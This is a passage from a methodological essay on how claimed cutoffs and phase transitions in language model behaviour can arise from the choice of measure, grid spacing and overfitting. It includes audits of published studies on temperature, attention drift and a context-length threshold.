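A sharp change can also have a trivial cause. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models changed their output abruptly between 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues think this is because the models' tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 on as two. The Llama and Mistral models split numbers differently and had no peak there.

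### Temperature and the word-frequency control

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Arnold and colleagues varied the temperature for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and a prompt from a web page. Linear dissimilarity peaked at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5, which they interpret as the boundaries between frozen, sensible and random text.

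They checked the locations using heat capacity, a quantity from physics that measures how fast average energy changes with temperature. They defined a text's energy as its negative log-probability at a temperature of 1. The heat capacity had peaks or dips close to the same two temperatures. This is limited support, because the energy comes from the same model and prompt, and a rapid change in the distribution of texts will often change their average energy too.

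Arnold and colleagues briefly mention a control experiment that is important for interpreting their result. They tested a very simple language model that picks words according to their overall frequency and ignores the words around them, and it also showed the transition at intermediate temperature. This model has no grammar, no context and no interaction between words, so the peak at 0.5 is not evidence that any of these changed in Pythia. They say the change is perhaps better described as a crossover, a smooth change concentrated in a limited range, than as a phase transition in the strict sense.

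A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a sampler draws each word independently, and one common word is a million times as frequent as each of 10,000 rare ones. At temperature T, the common word makes up a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,4 - 6/T}}$$

of the text. This is 99 percent at a temperature of 1, 50 percent at 1.5 and 9 percent at 2. The text goes from one repeated word to mostly rare words, but the formula is smooth. A search for the fastest change will still find a peak.

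Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, have since built a control that includes grammar. They generated sequences of up to 1,024 tokens from artificial tree-structured languages, using exact next-token probabilities instead of a trained network, and measured how much can be inferred about earlier tokens from the last one. This dependence would level off with distance in an ordered phase and decay exponentially in a disordered one. Instead, it fell as a power of the distance (a power law) at every temperature they tested, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature. A power law in text is therefore not enough to show that a model is at a critical temperature, although Kühn and Rosenow don't rule out real transitions in trained models.

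Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, reports a transition in several language models at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. He measured how the similarity between parts of a text falls with the distance between them. Arnold and colleagues found peaks at 0.02 and 0.5, but the two studies used different models and prompts as well as different measures, so we can't tell how much of the difference in temperature comes from the measure.

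Physicists would also check whether the change gets sharper as the system grows, because a finite system has no perfectly sharp transition. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) does this for an artificial language, with texts of 16 to 4,096 symbols. Arnold and colleagues generated only ten tokens at a time, so they have not shown that their temperature peaks get sharper as texts get longer.

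### Single snapshots that look like transitions

Arnold and colleagues also compared snapshots of Pythia taken during training. With L = 1 and seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?", the distance peaked near 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 training steps. But at each peak, the output changed at just one snapshot and then returned almost to what it had been, which they confirmed by comparing the snapshots on either side. With L = 6, a single odd snapshot has much less influence on the average.

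The distribution of the model's weights showed peaks at similar times, but whether the two are connected remains open. The outliers show that a large distance between neighbours is not enough for a transition, since the behaviour also has to stay changed.

### The scale of the control variable

The spacing of samples along the horizontal axis also affects where the cutoff falls. Arnold and colleagues' method descends from learning by confusion, in which a classifier tries to distinguish samples below a trial cutoff from those above it. Researchers move the trial cutoff across the range and look for a peak in accuracy away from the two ends. Issa and Scalettar showed in *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum* (2026) that this peak lies close to the maximum of the Fisher information with respect to whichever variable the samples are evenly spaced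 in.

One study analysed the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, on three grids, spaced evenly in temperature, in its logarithm and in its inverse. For a 32-by-32 lattice, the errors in the estimated transition point differed by a factor of two between grids. The estimates moved closer together in larger systems, so the physical transition was real, but at any finite size the estimate depended partly on the grid.

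Context lengths raise the same problem, since some researchers test them at equal steps and others at doublings. In *Instruction Capacity*, the odds that a model loses the text grow as its length to the power 3.5. Suppose half the attempts collapse at 10,000 tokens. With L = 1 and small steps, a search for the largest distance between neighbouring lengths would give these cutoffs:

| Spacing of the lengths | Cutoff by TV | Cutoff by JS divergence |
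|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, such as 100 tokens | 8,500 | 6,900 |
| Equal ratios, such as 1 percent | 10,000 | 10,000 |

All four numbers come from one smooth curve with no transition. Equal steps move the cutoff towards shorter lengths, because 100 extra tokens are a larger relative change for a short text than for a long one. Because JS divergence depends on the square of the rate of change, it shifts the cutoff further than TV does.

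### Four drift measures and a ceiling

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, claim to have found a threshold with several drift measures at once. They asked six open models questions from TruthfulQA and added a new snippet of context in each of 15 rounds. The snippets were either mostly accurate and relevant, or distracting. The models gave more false answers as the context grew. Wei, Wang and colleagues compared each round with the original question in four ways:

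- the cosine distance between the model's internal states for the last token;
- the change in the entropy of its attention, which is higher when attention is spread over more tokens;
- the JS divergence between the attention distributions;
- the Spearman correlation between the rankings of tokens by attention.

They report that all four measures levelled off after about five to seven rounds. When JS divergence reached about 0.69 and the Spearman correlation approached zero, they say, the model's attention "locked" and its false answers became hard to correct. Their figures for Falcon3-7B with relevant context don't fit a shared threshold:

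| Round | Cosine distance | Change in entropy | JS divergence | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.343 | 1.12 | 0.674 | −0.093 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 1.63 | 0.686 | −0.037 |
| 9 | 0.303 | 2.10 | 0.690 | −0.013 |
| 15 | 0.307 | 2.32 | 0.691 | −0.008 |

Cosine distance was highest in the first round, and entropy was still rising in the last. JS divergence did level off, but it had reached 97 percent of its maximum after one snippet and could rise little further. That maximum is 0.693 with natural logarithms, which fit the values Wei, Wang and colleagues report. They describe the measure as running from 0 to 1, which would make 0.69 look like a level the models had settled at rather than the maximum.

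The method of comparison probably explains much of this. Later prompts are much longer than the original question, so their attention distributions are longer too. Wei, Wang and colleagues pad the shorter distribution with values close to zero. Any attention to the added tokens then falls where the original distribution is close to zero, which pushes JS divergence towards its maximum regardless of what the snippets contain. With distracting context, the first-round values were between 0.677 and 0.679 in all six models, which suggests that they reflect the set-up more than the individual model.

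The Spearman correlation has no break either. From round 3 on, it declines smoothly, with a size of roughly 0.11 to 0.12 divided by the round number. Wei, Wang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.66 between the levelling-off and how correctable the false answers were, but they don't describe an experiment in which they tried to correct those answers. To test for locking, they could insert the same correction after different numbers of rounds and measure how often it works. A comparison with neutral filler of the same length would show how much of the drift comes from length alone.

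### Probes that share the same text

Researchers often treat agreement between several measures as confirmation that a transition is real. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They repeated the training with five seeds, sampled 30,000 tokens at each checkpoint, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250, correct words became longer, the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell, and two statistics of word counts changed. The training and validation losses stayed smooth. Hong and Hong argue that the transition cannot be an artefact of any one measure because so many independent measures changed together.

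The measures are not independent, because they all come from the same generated text. The two count statistics are especially close. Hong and Hong cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio, the index of dispersion, is 1 for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and independent events. They also measured the KL divergence between the distribution of the counts and a Poisson distribution.

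In the main pattern they found, which they call the dispersion flip, the ratio for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the ratio for incorrect words did the reverse. A smooth improvement would produce the same flip. If each word is correct with probability s, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has a mean of 21s and a variance of 21s(1 − s), so

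$$\text{dispersion of correct words} = 1 - s, \qquad \text{dispersion of incorrect words} = s.$$

The ratios are 0.9 and 0.1 when 10 percent of the words are correct, and 0.1 and 0.9 when 90 percent are. In this model the KL divergence also depends only on s, the share of correct words, so all these statistics give the same information.

This doesn't explain everything Hong and Hong saw. Around the proposed transition, the ratio for correct words briefly moved back towards 1 while their KL divergence rose, which a steady increase in s wouldn't cause. The agreement between five separate training runs is also better evidence than the agreement between statistics. Hong and Hong could find out how much remains unexplained by fitting a smooth curve to the share of correct words, simulating text from it and calculating the same statistics.

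Independent measures are hard to find. Calculating each one from a fresh sample of text removes shared sampling noise, but two measures of the same property will still be correlated. For the tutor, combining a reviewer's judgement with a test of whether the student can solve the next problem would be more informative than using two distances between the same embeddings.

### Differences that a similarity score misses

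A significance test on text can detect a change only if the chosen score reflects it. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) test whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. They sample answers to both versions of the prompt and embed them. They calculate the cosine similarity between pairs of answers to the original prompt, and between answers to the original prompt and answers to the changed one. They then apply a permutation test to the distance between these two sets of similarities.

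In one experiment they asked a health question and told the model to act as one of eight characters, four medical and four not, such as a comedian and a child. The number of characters with a significant effect depended on the last distance in the procedure:

| Distance between the two sets | Characters with p < 0.05, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| JS divergence | 2 |
| Euclidean | 3 |
| Wasserstein | 3 |
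| Energy distance (three versions) | 8 each |

Wasserstein distance measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Energy distance compares the gaps between values from different distributions with the gaps between values from the same distribution. The choice of embedding mattered as much as the choice of distance. In a separate comparison, three characters were significant with OpenAI's Ada embeddings, and eight were significant with each of three other embedding models.

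Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the broad pattern was stable. It was for some characters, such as the child, which had the largest effect with every embedding. But the robot from the future had a larger effect than the comedian only with Ada. The comedian's effect was five to ten times as large as the robot's with two of the other embeddings, and more than four times as large with the third. In a summary table, they describe the significance decisions as consistent across distance measures, which is hard to reconcile with counts of 2 and 8.

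Rauba and colleagues note that a negative result means only that the test detected no shift in the chosen similarity. The answers may still differ in other ways. For example, if an embedding gives nearly the same vector to "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg", the test could miss a change from one to the other, even though the difference would matter to a patient.

A distance measure that misses effects can also create a false cutoff. When Rauba and colleagues lengthened the prompt, two characters had a significant effect at 700 tokens and none did at 800 or 900. Characters may still influence the model at those lengths without the test detecting it. By default, the test uses JS divergence and Ada embeddings, which found the fewest effects in the two comparisons. A more sensitive measure might put the cutoff much further out or find none.

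### Reporting sensitivity to the measure

A researcher who proposes a cutoff can check how much it depends on the measure without generating much new data:

1. Choose a main measure before looking for the cutoff, and explain why it suits the behaviour in question. Report the formula, the embedding model, the base of the logarithm, any padding and the order of averaging and conversion.
2. Give the smallest and largest possible values of the measure, along with its typical value for repeated runs of an unchanged model. A curve that flattens just below its maximum needs a measure without that ceiling.
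3. Score the same outputs with at least two other measures that are not conversions of the main one. For unit vectors, Euclidean distance adds nothing to cosine distance for single answers. A judgement of the answers' content usually adds more than another formula on the same embeddings.
4. Repeat the whole search with each measure, and correct for having tried several. Report every cutoff with its interval, including the measures that gave none.
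5. Change the segment length, make the grid finer near the cutoff, and compare equal steps with equal ratios. Check that the behaviour stays changed on the far side.
6. Run the same analysis on a control that has no transition, such as text from a word-frequency sampler or data simulated from a smooth curve. If the control gives a similar peak, the peak is not evidence of a transition.
7. Where the measures disagree, read outputs from both sides of each proposed cutoff to find out what changed.

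For the tutor, the company might find a cutoff of 0.50 with cosine distance and 1.00 with Euclidean distance. For single answers embedded as unit vectors, these are the same cutoff, so the company should count them as one result. If reviewers' ratings of the same conversations worsened steadily from a drift of 0.2 to 0.9, the company should also report that, and say that the break at 0.50 appears only in the embeddings.

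## Whether the cutoff holds on data that did not suggest it

A search for a cutoff tends to overfit, meaning that it fits chance variation in the data along with any real pattern. If a few of the tutor's conversations with drift just above 0.47 happen to fail, the search may return 0.47, and those same failures then count as evidence for it. Chance variation will differ in new conversations, so the difference between the two sides of the cutoff will usually shrink, and a new search will probably return a different cutoff.

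The simplest safeguard is sample splitting. The analyst randomly divides her 200 conversations into two halves, searches for a cutoff in the first, and tests only that cutoff in the second. Because the second half did not influence the choice, the p-value there needs no correction for the search.

Splitting the data between finding the cutoff and testing it reduces statistical power. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a jump using all the data has only about a 51 percent chance using half. Keeping three quarters for the test raises this to 68 percent but leaves only 50 conversations for the search. The analyst also has to stick with one split, because trying several and reporting the best would be another search.

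Testing on held-out data doesn't correct for using the wrong null hypothesis, either. If the search in the first half of the artificial example picks a cutoff of 0.5, the failure rates above and below it will differ significantly in the second half about 86 percent of the time, even though the example has no transition. This happens because the steady rise in failures is real and appears in both halves. To confirm a transition, the analyst has to compare the jump with a smooth curve in the held-out half too.

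### Cross-validation

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The analyst divides the conversations into five groups, called folds. She leaves out one fold, searches for the cutoff in the other four, and measures how well it predicts failures in the fold she left out. She repeats this until she has left out each fold once.

She has to search again each time. Suppose drift has nothing to do with failure, so that any difference at the best cutoff is due to chance. If she fixes the best cutoff in all 200 conversations and then measures the difference in each fold, the average will be about as inflated as before, because every fold helped to choose the cutoff. If she repeats the search without the test fold, the expected difference in that fold is zero. (The "five-method cross-validation" in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* is something else, a comparison of five ways to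 locate a cutoff.)

The five cutoffs show how stable the search is, but they will agree more closely than cutoffs from five separate studies would, because any two searches share three quarters of their data. They can also agree when there is no transition. With 20,000 conversations from the artificial example, all five would be close to 0.5. The analyst should therefore also fit a smooth curve in every round and compare its predictions with those of the cutoff model on the omitted fold.

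Cross-validation loses less power than a single split because every conversation contributes to both the search and the test. But the five results are not independent, so an ordinary test that treats them as five replications will overstate the evidence. To get a valid p-value, she can simulate data sets from the smooth curve and run the whole cross-validation on each.

### Testing on the same data

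Selective inference, also called post-selection inference, does not require splitting the data because it compares the result only with data sets that would have led to the same test. Carrington and Fearnhead (2023), in *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints*, call the problem this method solves "double peeking".

Suppose an algorithm reports a change only where the difference is at least 1.5 standard errors, and it reports one with a difference of 2.5. The ordinary p-value is 0.012. But differences below 1.5 would never have reached the test, so the right comparison is with those above it:

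$$p = \frac{P(|Z| \ge 2.5)}{P(|Z| \ge 1.5)} = \frac{0.0124}{0.1336} = 0.093.$$

A difference of four standard errors would still have a p-value of about 0.0005.

Real algorithms have more complicated selection rules. Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, work out the rule for each detected point by shifting the data on either side of it to make the difference in means larger or smaller. They find every size of difference for which the algorithm would still report that point, then calculate the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to those sizes.

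*Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms with Application to Copy Number Variation* (2018) analyses DNA measurements from one chromosome of a human cell line. Direct examination of the chromosomes confirmed a change at one of two locations but not at the other. At the false location, an ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 0.0005, while two post-selection tests gave 0.050 and 0.027. The post-selection tests made the false change much less convincing, though one of the two results would still have counted as significant.

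How much power the method loses depends on how narrowly it restricts the comparison. An earlier method considered only data sets in which the algorithm found all the same points, in the same order and with changes in the same directions. Jewell and colleagues compared a similar method with three less restrictive tests, using data on the chemical composition of a stretch of human DNA in which the algorithms had reported 38 changes. The restrictive test found 15 of them significant, and the others found 25 to 27. In simulations, their best test also had more power than sample splitting, which often missed changes because it searched only half the data. Carrington and Fearnhead increased power further by also simulating new noise around the detected point, and about ten simulated data sets were enough for a noticeable improvement.

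These tests assume independent, normally distributed errors, which single pass-or-fail outcomes don't have. Their null hypothesis also assumes that the average is constant near the detected point, so a steady slope can produce a small p-value. Jewell and colleagues say one of their algorithms would be hard to extend to kinks. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (2024), also by Carrington and Fearnhead, covers changes in spread, so it would suit a model whose answers become more erratic without getting worse on average.

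### Which data count as new

How to split the data depends on what the claim covers. If the observations are single turns, a random split will put turns from the same conversation in both halves, and the second half will share many of the chance patterns in the first.

In Fukushima's debates between model agents, the apparent tipping point reflected how hard the questions were. A random split of the debates would have put the same questions in both halves, so the same tipping point would have appeared in each.

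| The claim covers | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| New prompts for the same model | Whole prompts, with all their responses |
| The same model trained again | Whole training runs, with all their snapshots |
| Language models in general | Whole model families, with all their versions |

Each row leaves fewer independent units than the one above. If a company tests its cutoff on four held-out model families and failures jump upwards in all four, the p-value for the direction alone is 1/16, or 0.06. The company would need a fifth family to get below 0.05, even if it had millions of responses from each family.

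Sometimes the grouping does not matter. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained a classifier to tell whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a scientific claim, using data from about 58,000 papers, most with several claims. They expected splitting the data by claim to inflate the score, since claims from one paper would fall on both sides of the split. When they split by paper instead and changed nothing else, the score moved by only 0.0003, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

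A much larger, unexpected leak came from the data's links between claims and evidence, because the type of link revealed the answer. Splitting the data correctly would not have caught it. The score was a perfect 1.0000 with the links visible but 0.8535 with them hidden, no better than a simple comparison of how similar the two texts were.

### One gene and three cutpoints

Cancer research has a recent example of a cutoff that changes from one data set to the next. Laboratory experiments had suggested that a gene called TMEM164 helps glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, resist radiation. A comparison of patients with high and low activity of the gene seemed to support this, but it used a single database and an unspecified cutoff. Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, 2026) checked whether the gene's activity was linked to survival in three separate groups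 of patients, one from an American database (TCGA) and two from a Chinese one (CGGA).

They first used the full range of gene activity, without a cutoff. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death at any given time, was 0.95 for each standard deviation of extra activity in TCGA, and 1.19 and 1.26 in the two CGGA groups. None of these differed significantly from 1, which would mean no effect. They then searched each group for the cutpoint that best separated the patients, and corrected the p-values for the search:

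| Group | Patients | Position of the best cutpoint | Hazard ratio, high against low | p before correction | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | 153 | 25th percentile | 0.71 | 0.0825 | 0.700 |
| CGGA-693 | 104 | About the 50th | 1.83 | 0.0041 | 0.094 |
| CGGA-325 | 73 | 67th percentile | 1.79 | 0.0295 | 0.498 |

A researcher who had only CGGA-693 could have reported that high activity raises the risk of death by 83 percent, with a p-value of 0.0041. After correction the result is no longer significant, and the other two groups don't support the cutpoint. In TCGA, high activity appears to protect patients instead. The two Chinese cutpoints look similar in raw units, at 3.28 and 3.55, but the first splits its group roughly in half while the second leaves two thirds of the patients below it.

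Donnini and colleagues also compared a straight line with a flexible curve in each group. The curve did not fit significantly better (p = 0.33, 0.50 and 0.61). Their conclusion that there is no threshold effect is too strong, because a test on 73 to 153 patients could easily miss a moderate bend. The data also do not rule out a link between the gene and survival, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the hazard ratio in the three groups combined ran from 0.77 to 1.61. They can conclude that the data from these patients provide no reproducible evidence for a cutoff.

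### Thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers can also avoid overfitting by choosing the threshold before they have any results. Before computing anything, Rabby and Auer created a file listing every threshold that would decide a question, and they did not change it afterwards. The data had to pass several checks before they trained the classifier on supporting and contradicting evidence. At most 20 percent of the contradicting evidence could be exact duplicates, and a measure of how much more generic it was than the supporting evidence could not exceed 0.15.

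The data failed both checks, with 25.96 percent duplicates and a score of 0.2377. Much of the supposed evidence was placeholder text. Rabby and Auer reported the failure and concluded that the data could not support the test they had planned. Without a written limit, it would have been tempting to decide that 30 percent was acceptable. They used three random seeds for this part of the study and five for most of the rest, but the whole study draws on one collection of papers. The 20 percent limit is also only a decision rule. Setting it early shows that they didn't fit it to the result, but it doesn't show that anything changes at 20 percent.

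*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests a threshold chosen on one problem on another. Training a language model with coarsely rounded numbers can go well for thousands of steps and then collapse. Xie and colleagues built a controller that monitors the model's attention scores. When the monitored value first exceeds 30, the controller permanently switches on a step that rescales the vectors used to compute those scores. They chose 30 by comparing runs that stayed healthy with runs that later collapsed, all with the same kind of rounding error.

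They then applied the same threshold to a different rounding error. The controller switched on in both runs they tried, at steps 4,600 and 5,600, and both runs finished almost as well as runs that used the rescaling from the start. An unprotected run with the same settings collapsed.

Afterwards they varied the threshold. With two seeds at each setting from 10 to 100, no protected run collapsed under either kind of error. With one seed under the second error, even a threshold of 1,000 worked, because the controller switched on at step 5,900 and the unprotected run collapsed only at step 8,500.

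This is good evidence that the controller works and that its threshold doesn't need to be set precisely. It is also evidence that nothing special happens at 30. One run with no added rounding error crossed 30 and never collapsed.

Both runs succeeded, but with only two seeds the true failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent interval). Testing more thresholds on the same two seeds would not help much. In another experiment, six protected runs survived while their six unprotected counterparts collapsed, which lowers the limit to 39 percent. However, those runs used a different model design, and Xie and colleagues had already seen some results from that design when they chose the threshold of 30. The experiment with the second rounding error is therefore a cleaner test of the threshold, although it has fewer runs.

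### A cutoff predicted by theory

A theory can also supply a cutoff before anyone looks at the data. If measurements then show a break at exactly that value, overfitting is an unlikely explanation. But this only works if the theory applies to the subject and the data could have contradicted it.

Psychology has a famous failure of this kind. In 2005, Fredrickson and Losada claimed that people flourish when the ratio of their positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish outside that range. They took these values from the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of how a heated fluid circulates. They said the lower value applied to individuals, couples and groups of any size. As confirmation, they reported that the ratio averaged 3.2 among flourishing students and 2.3 among languishing ones.

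In *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013) showed that the theory had no basis. Anyone who applies such equations to emotions has to define variables that change smoothly, give reasons to think they evolve without outside influence or randomness, and justify the particular equations and constants. The work behind the ratio arguably met part of the first condition, but neither of the others.

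The constants matter because they determine where the behaviour of the equations changes. In the Lorenz equations, steady circulation becomes unstable when the parameter r, which measures the tendency to circulate, passes

$$r_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\sigma(\sigma + b + 3)}{\sigma - b - 1},$$

where σ and b describe the fluid and its flow. With σ = 10 and b = 8/3, this gives 24.7. With σ = 16 and b = 4, it gives 33.5. Researchers mostly use the first pair because an early paper on convection chose it as an illustration. A cutoff that depends on such constants can't be a universal fact about people unless somebody shows that the constants describe people.

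The student data did not really test the cutoff either. The two averages lie on either side of 2.9013, but also of 2.5 and 3.1. Flourishing students would also have the higher average if flourishing rose steadily with the ratio, with no break. To test the cutoff, Fredrickson and Losada would have needed to estimate the location of a break from the data and show that a smooth curve fits worse. They would also have needed to check whether the interval around the estimated break included 2.9013 and was narrow enough to exclude other plausible values.

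By April 2013, other scholarly works had cited the 2005 paper 322 times. Rusu and Colomeischi's *Positivity Ratio and Well-Being Among Teachers* (2020) still described 2.9 as a critical value after it had been refuted. But *From wisdom to efficacy*, a study of university students, used the ratio as a continuous measure with no cutoff. The ratio may well be useful in that form, since Brown and colleagues objected to the critical values, not to comparing positive and negative emotions.

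### What a replication has to reproduce

A transition replicates only if new data show a jump or kink that is in about the same place, goes in the same direction, and is still large enough to matter.

To check the cutoff's location, the researchers should repeat the whole search on the new data, with the same metric and the same range of cutoffs. The most informative sample is one with a different spread of values. Suppose the company repeats its search on conversations with drift scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. The best cutoff will move to about 0.3, the middle of the new range, if failures rise in a straight line, but it will stay near 0.5 if failures jump from 10 to 60 percent at that score. The heart-failure cutoffs for oxygen uptake failed this kind of test because they moved with the average of each group of patients.

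The jump has to be measured at the original cutoff, relative to a smooth curve. It will probably be smaller than the first study's inflated estimate. A smaller jump can still count as a successful replication if its confidence interval lies above the smallest jump the company cares about. If the interval includes both zero and the original estimate, the replication was too small to settle the question.

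The direction is the easiest of the three to reproduce, since it would match half the time by chance alone. A reversal, as in the glioblastoma data, is a clear warning if both estimates are reasonably precise, but in small samples it may be noise.

### Exploratory cutoffs

Some researchers will reasonably object that these standards are too strict for early work. Nobody can fix a cutoff in advance the first time they look at a new behaviour, and a rough value helps them decide where to collect more data. Xie and colleagues first read their threshold of 30 off a few training runs, and it became more credible when they applied it unchanged to a new fault.

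How researchers describe such a value matters. Donnini and colleagues ran several unplanned subgroup analyses and reported all of them as exploratory. In one subgroup of 23 patients, each standard deviation of extra gene activity was associated with an 85 percent higher risk of death (p = 0.012). In the same subgroup of the other Chinese data set, the increase was only 3 percent. The team published both figures and told readers not to take the first at face value.

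The company could treat its own cutoff in the same way. It could report that it found 0.5 by searching between 0.1 and 0.9 in 200 conversations, list the other drift measures it tried, and say that it has not yet tested the cutoff on new conversations. In the meantime, it could start restarting conversations at 0.5 if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But those restarts will cut short the conversations it needs for the test, so it should let a random share of them continue past 0.5.

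## An audit of a published context-length threshold

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou report that Qwen2.5-7B performs much worse once a text fills 43.2 percent of the model's maximum context length, or about 56,600 of 131,072 tokens. Around this cutoff, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.556 to 0.302. Scores for texts below 40 percent of the maximum length and texts above 50 percent differ with a p-value below 0.001 and a Cohen's d of 8.2.

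The design has several strengths. Wang, Min and Zou left every text at its natural length, whereas other researchers often cut or pad texts to reach a chosen length. They argue that cutting can remove the information a question needs and that padding can disturb the model's attention. They asked 1,000 questions, 500 from SQuAD, which uses short Wikipedia passages, and 500 from NarrativeQA, which uses whole books and film scripts. They used five methods to look for the cutoff and made their code public. Text length and F1 are separate measurements, so comparing them isn't circular.

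### Short texts from one dataset, long texts from another

All the SQuAD texts fill less than 10 percent of the window. The NarrativeQA texts fill 68.3 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points. If their lengths are roughly normally distributed, about 33 of the 500 fill less than 40 percent of the window, 49 fill between 40 and 50 percent, and 418 fill more than 50 percent. Wang, Min and Zou say that every ten-point range has at least 20 samples, which would mean that 40 or more NarrativeQA texts fill less than 40 percent. Either way, over 90 percent of the short texts in the t-test come from SQuAD, and all the long ones come from NarrativeQA.

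A test like this can be highly significant even if length has no effect. Suppose the model averaged 0.584 on SQuAD and 0.278 on NarrativeQA, regardless of text length. With 33 NarrativeQA texts below 40 percent, the average would be 0.565 below the cutoff and 0.278 above it, exactly as published.

The change of dataset doesn't explain the reported drop, however. SQuAD ends at 10 percent of the window, and the drop comes between 40 and 50 percent, where every text is from NarrativeQA. If the drop were due to NarrativeQA being harder, scores would already be low at 20 percent. The evidence for a drop therefore depends on a few dozen of the shorter NarrativeQA texts. Those are enough to detect a large difference between shorter and longer stories, but not to show the shape of the curve in between.

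The stories have their natural lengths, so the shorter ones may also differ in style and plot, as a film script of 45,000 tokens does from a novel of 90,000. NarrativeQA has about 30 questions per story, and questions about the same story share its length and difficulty. If the 49 or so questions between 40 and 50 percent came from only a few stories, one confusing novel could produce much of the drop.

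The published text lengths also need checking. Wang, Min and Zou say in one place that the SQuAD texts fill 5 to 10 percent of the context window, which is about 6,600 to 13,100 tokens, and in another that they fill less than 1 percent. They also give an average length of 700 characters, which is fewer than 200 tokens. For NarrativeQA, the average length rises from 85,000 to 95,000 tokens after they remove the longest texts, although removing those texts should lower it.

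### Removing the right and the wrong answers

An answer scores 1 if it contains the reference answer anywhere. Before searching for the cutoff, Wang, Min and Zou removed all scores of exactly 0 or 1, leaving only the partly right answers. They regarded the zeros as invalid outputs and thought perfect matches might not reflect true performance.

The search could therefore miss a real collapse. Suppose 60 percent of the answers about short texts are right, 10 percent are wrong, and the rest are partly right with an average score of 0.56. For long texts, suppose 20 percent are right, 50 percent are wrong, and the rest again average 0.56. The overall average falls from 0.77 to 0.37, but the scores used in the search still average 0.56. Conversely, the scores of the partly right answers can drop while the share of right answers stays the same.

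The published correlations appear to use far fewer data points than there are answers. Below 40 percent of the context window, the correlation between length and F1 is −0.12 with a p-value of 0.15, which implies about 145 data points. Above 50 percent, the correlation is −0.08 with a p-value of 0.32, which implies about 157. These regions should contain roughly 530 and 420 answers, respectively. Either about two thirds of the answers are missing from these calculations, or the data points are averages.

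### Five methods on the same scores

Four of the five methods look for a peak between 30 and 60 percent of the window. A peak is a score at least as high as the five scores on either side of it. The methods discard a peak if scores rise again within the next ten points of context length, and they favour peaks followed by a lasting decline. Wang, Min and Zou give these methods different theoretical foundations, such as gradients and second derivatives, but all four use the same filter. The fifth method divides the range into 20 bins and picks the one with the highest average between 35 and 55 percent. Because of these search ranges, none of the five methods could have put the cutoff at 20 or 70 percent.

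The fifth method can return a cutoff even when F1 declines in a straight line. Suppose F1 fell steadily from 0.8 for an empty context to 0.1 for a full one. With bins five percentage points wide, F1 would be highest in the first bin of the search range, so the method would return 37.5 percent. The line would also pass the method's check for a sustained decline. The drop after that bin would be 13 percent, less than the 30 percent that Wang, Min and Zou require for a collapse, but the location would still be an artefact of the search range.

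The five estimates run from 41.8 to 45.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Wang, Min and Zou held out no data for this "cross-validation", so the standard deviation measures how much the methods' estimates differ on one set of answers. It doesn't measure how far the cutoff would move with new stories, which they could estimate by resampling whole stories and repeating the search each time.

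### Where a d of 8.2 could come from

Wang, Min and Zou give these statistics for the three regions:

| Share of maximum context | Mean F1 | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 percent | 0.565 | 0.021 | 0.512 | 0.598 |
| 40 to 50 percent | 0.429 | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.556 |
| 50 to 95 percent | 0.278 | 0.034 | 0.201 | 0.345 |

With equal weights for the two outer regions, the pooled standard deviation is 0.028 and

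$$d = \frac{0.565 - 0.278}{0.028} \approx 10.2.$$

Other weights give values between 8.4 and 13.7, so the published 8.2 doesn't follow from the published standard deviations.

A bigger problem is that these figures can hardly be scores for single answers. If an answer has *a* distinct words, the reference has *b*, and they share *k*, then F1 = 2*k*/(*a* + *b*). With one shared word, F1 can be 0.67 or 0.50 but nothing in between. With two shared words, the only possible value between 0.512 and 0.598 is 0.571. Hundreds of answers to varied questions would not all fall in such a narrow range, even with zeros and ones removed.

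The figures are probably averages of many answers, and averaging inflates d. Wang, Min and Zou plot a moving average over 50 samples. If the standard deviations came from averages of 50 independent answers, d for single answers would be about 10.2/√50, or 1.4. That is still large, but it would mostly reflect the difference between SQuAD and NarrativeQA.

### A cliff or a slope

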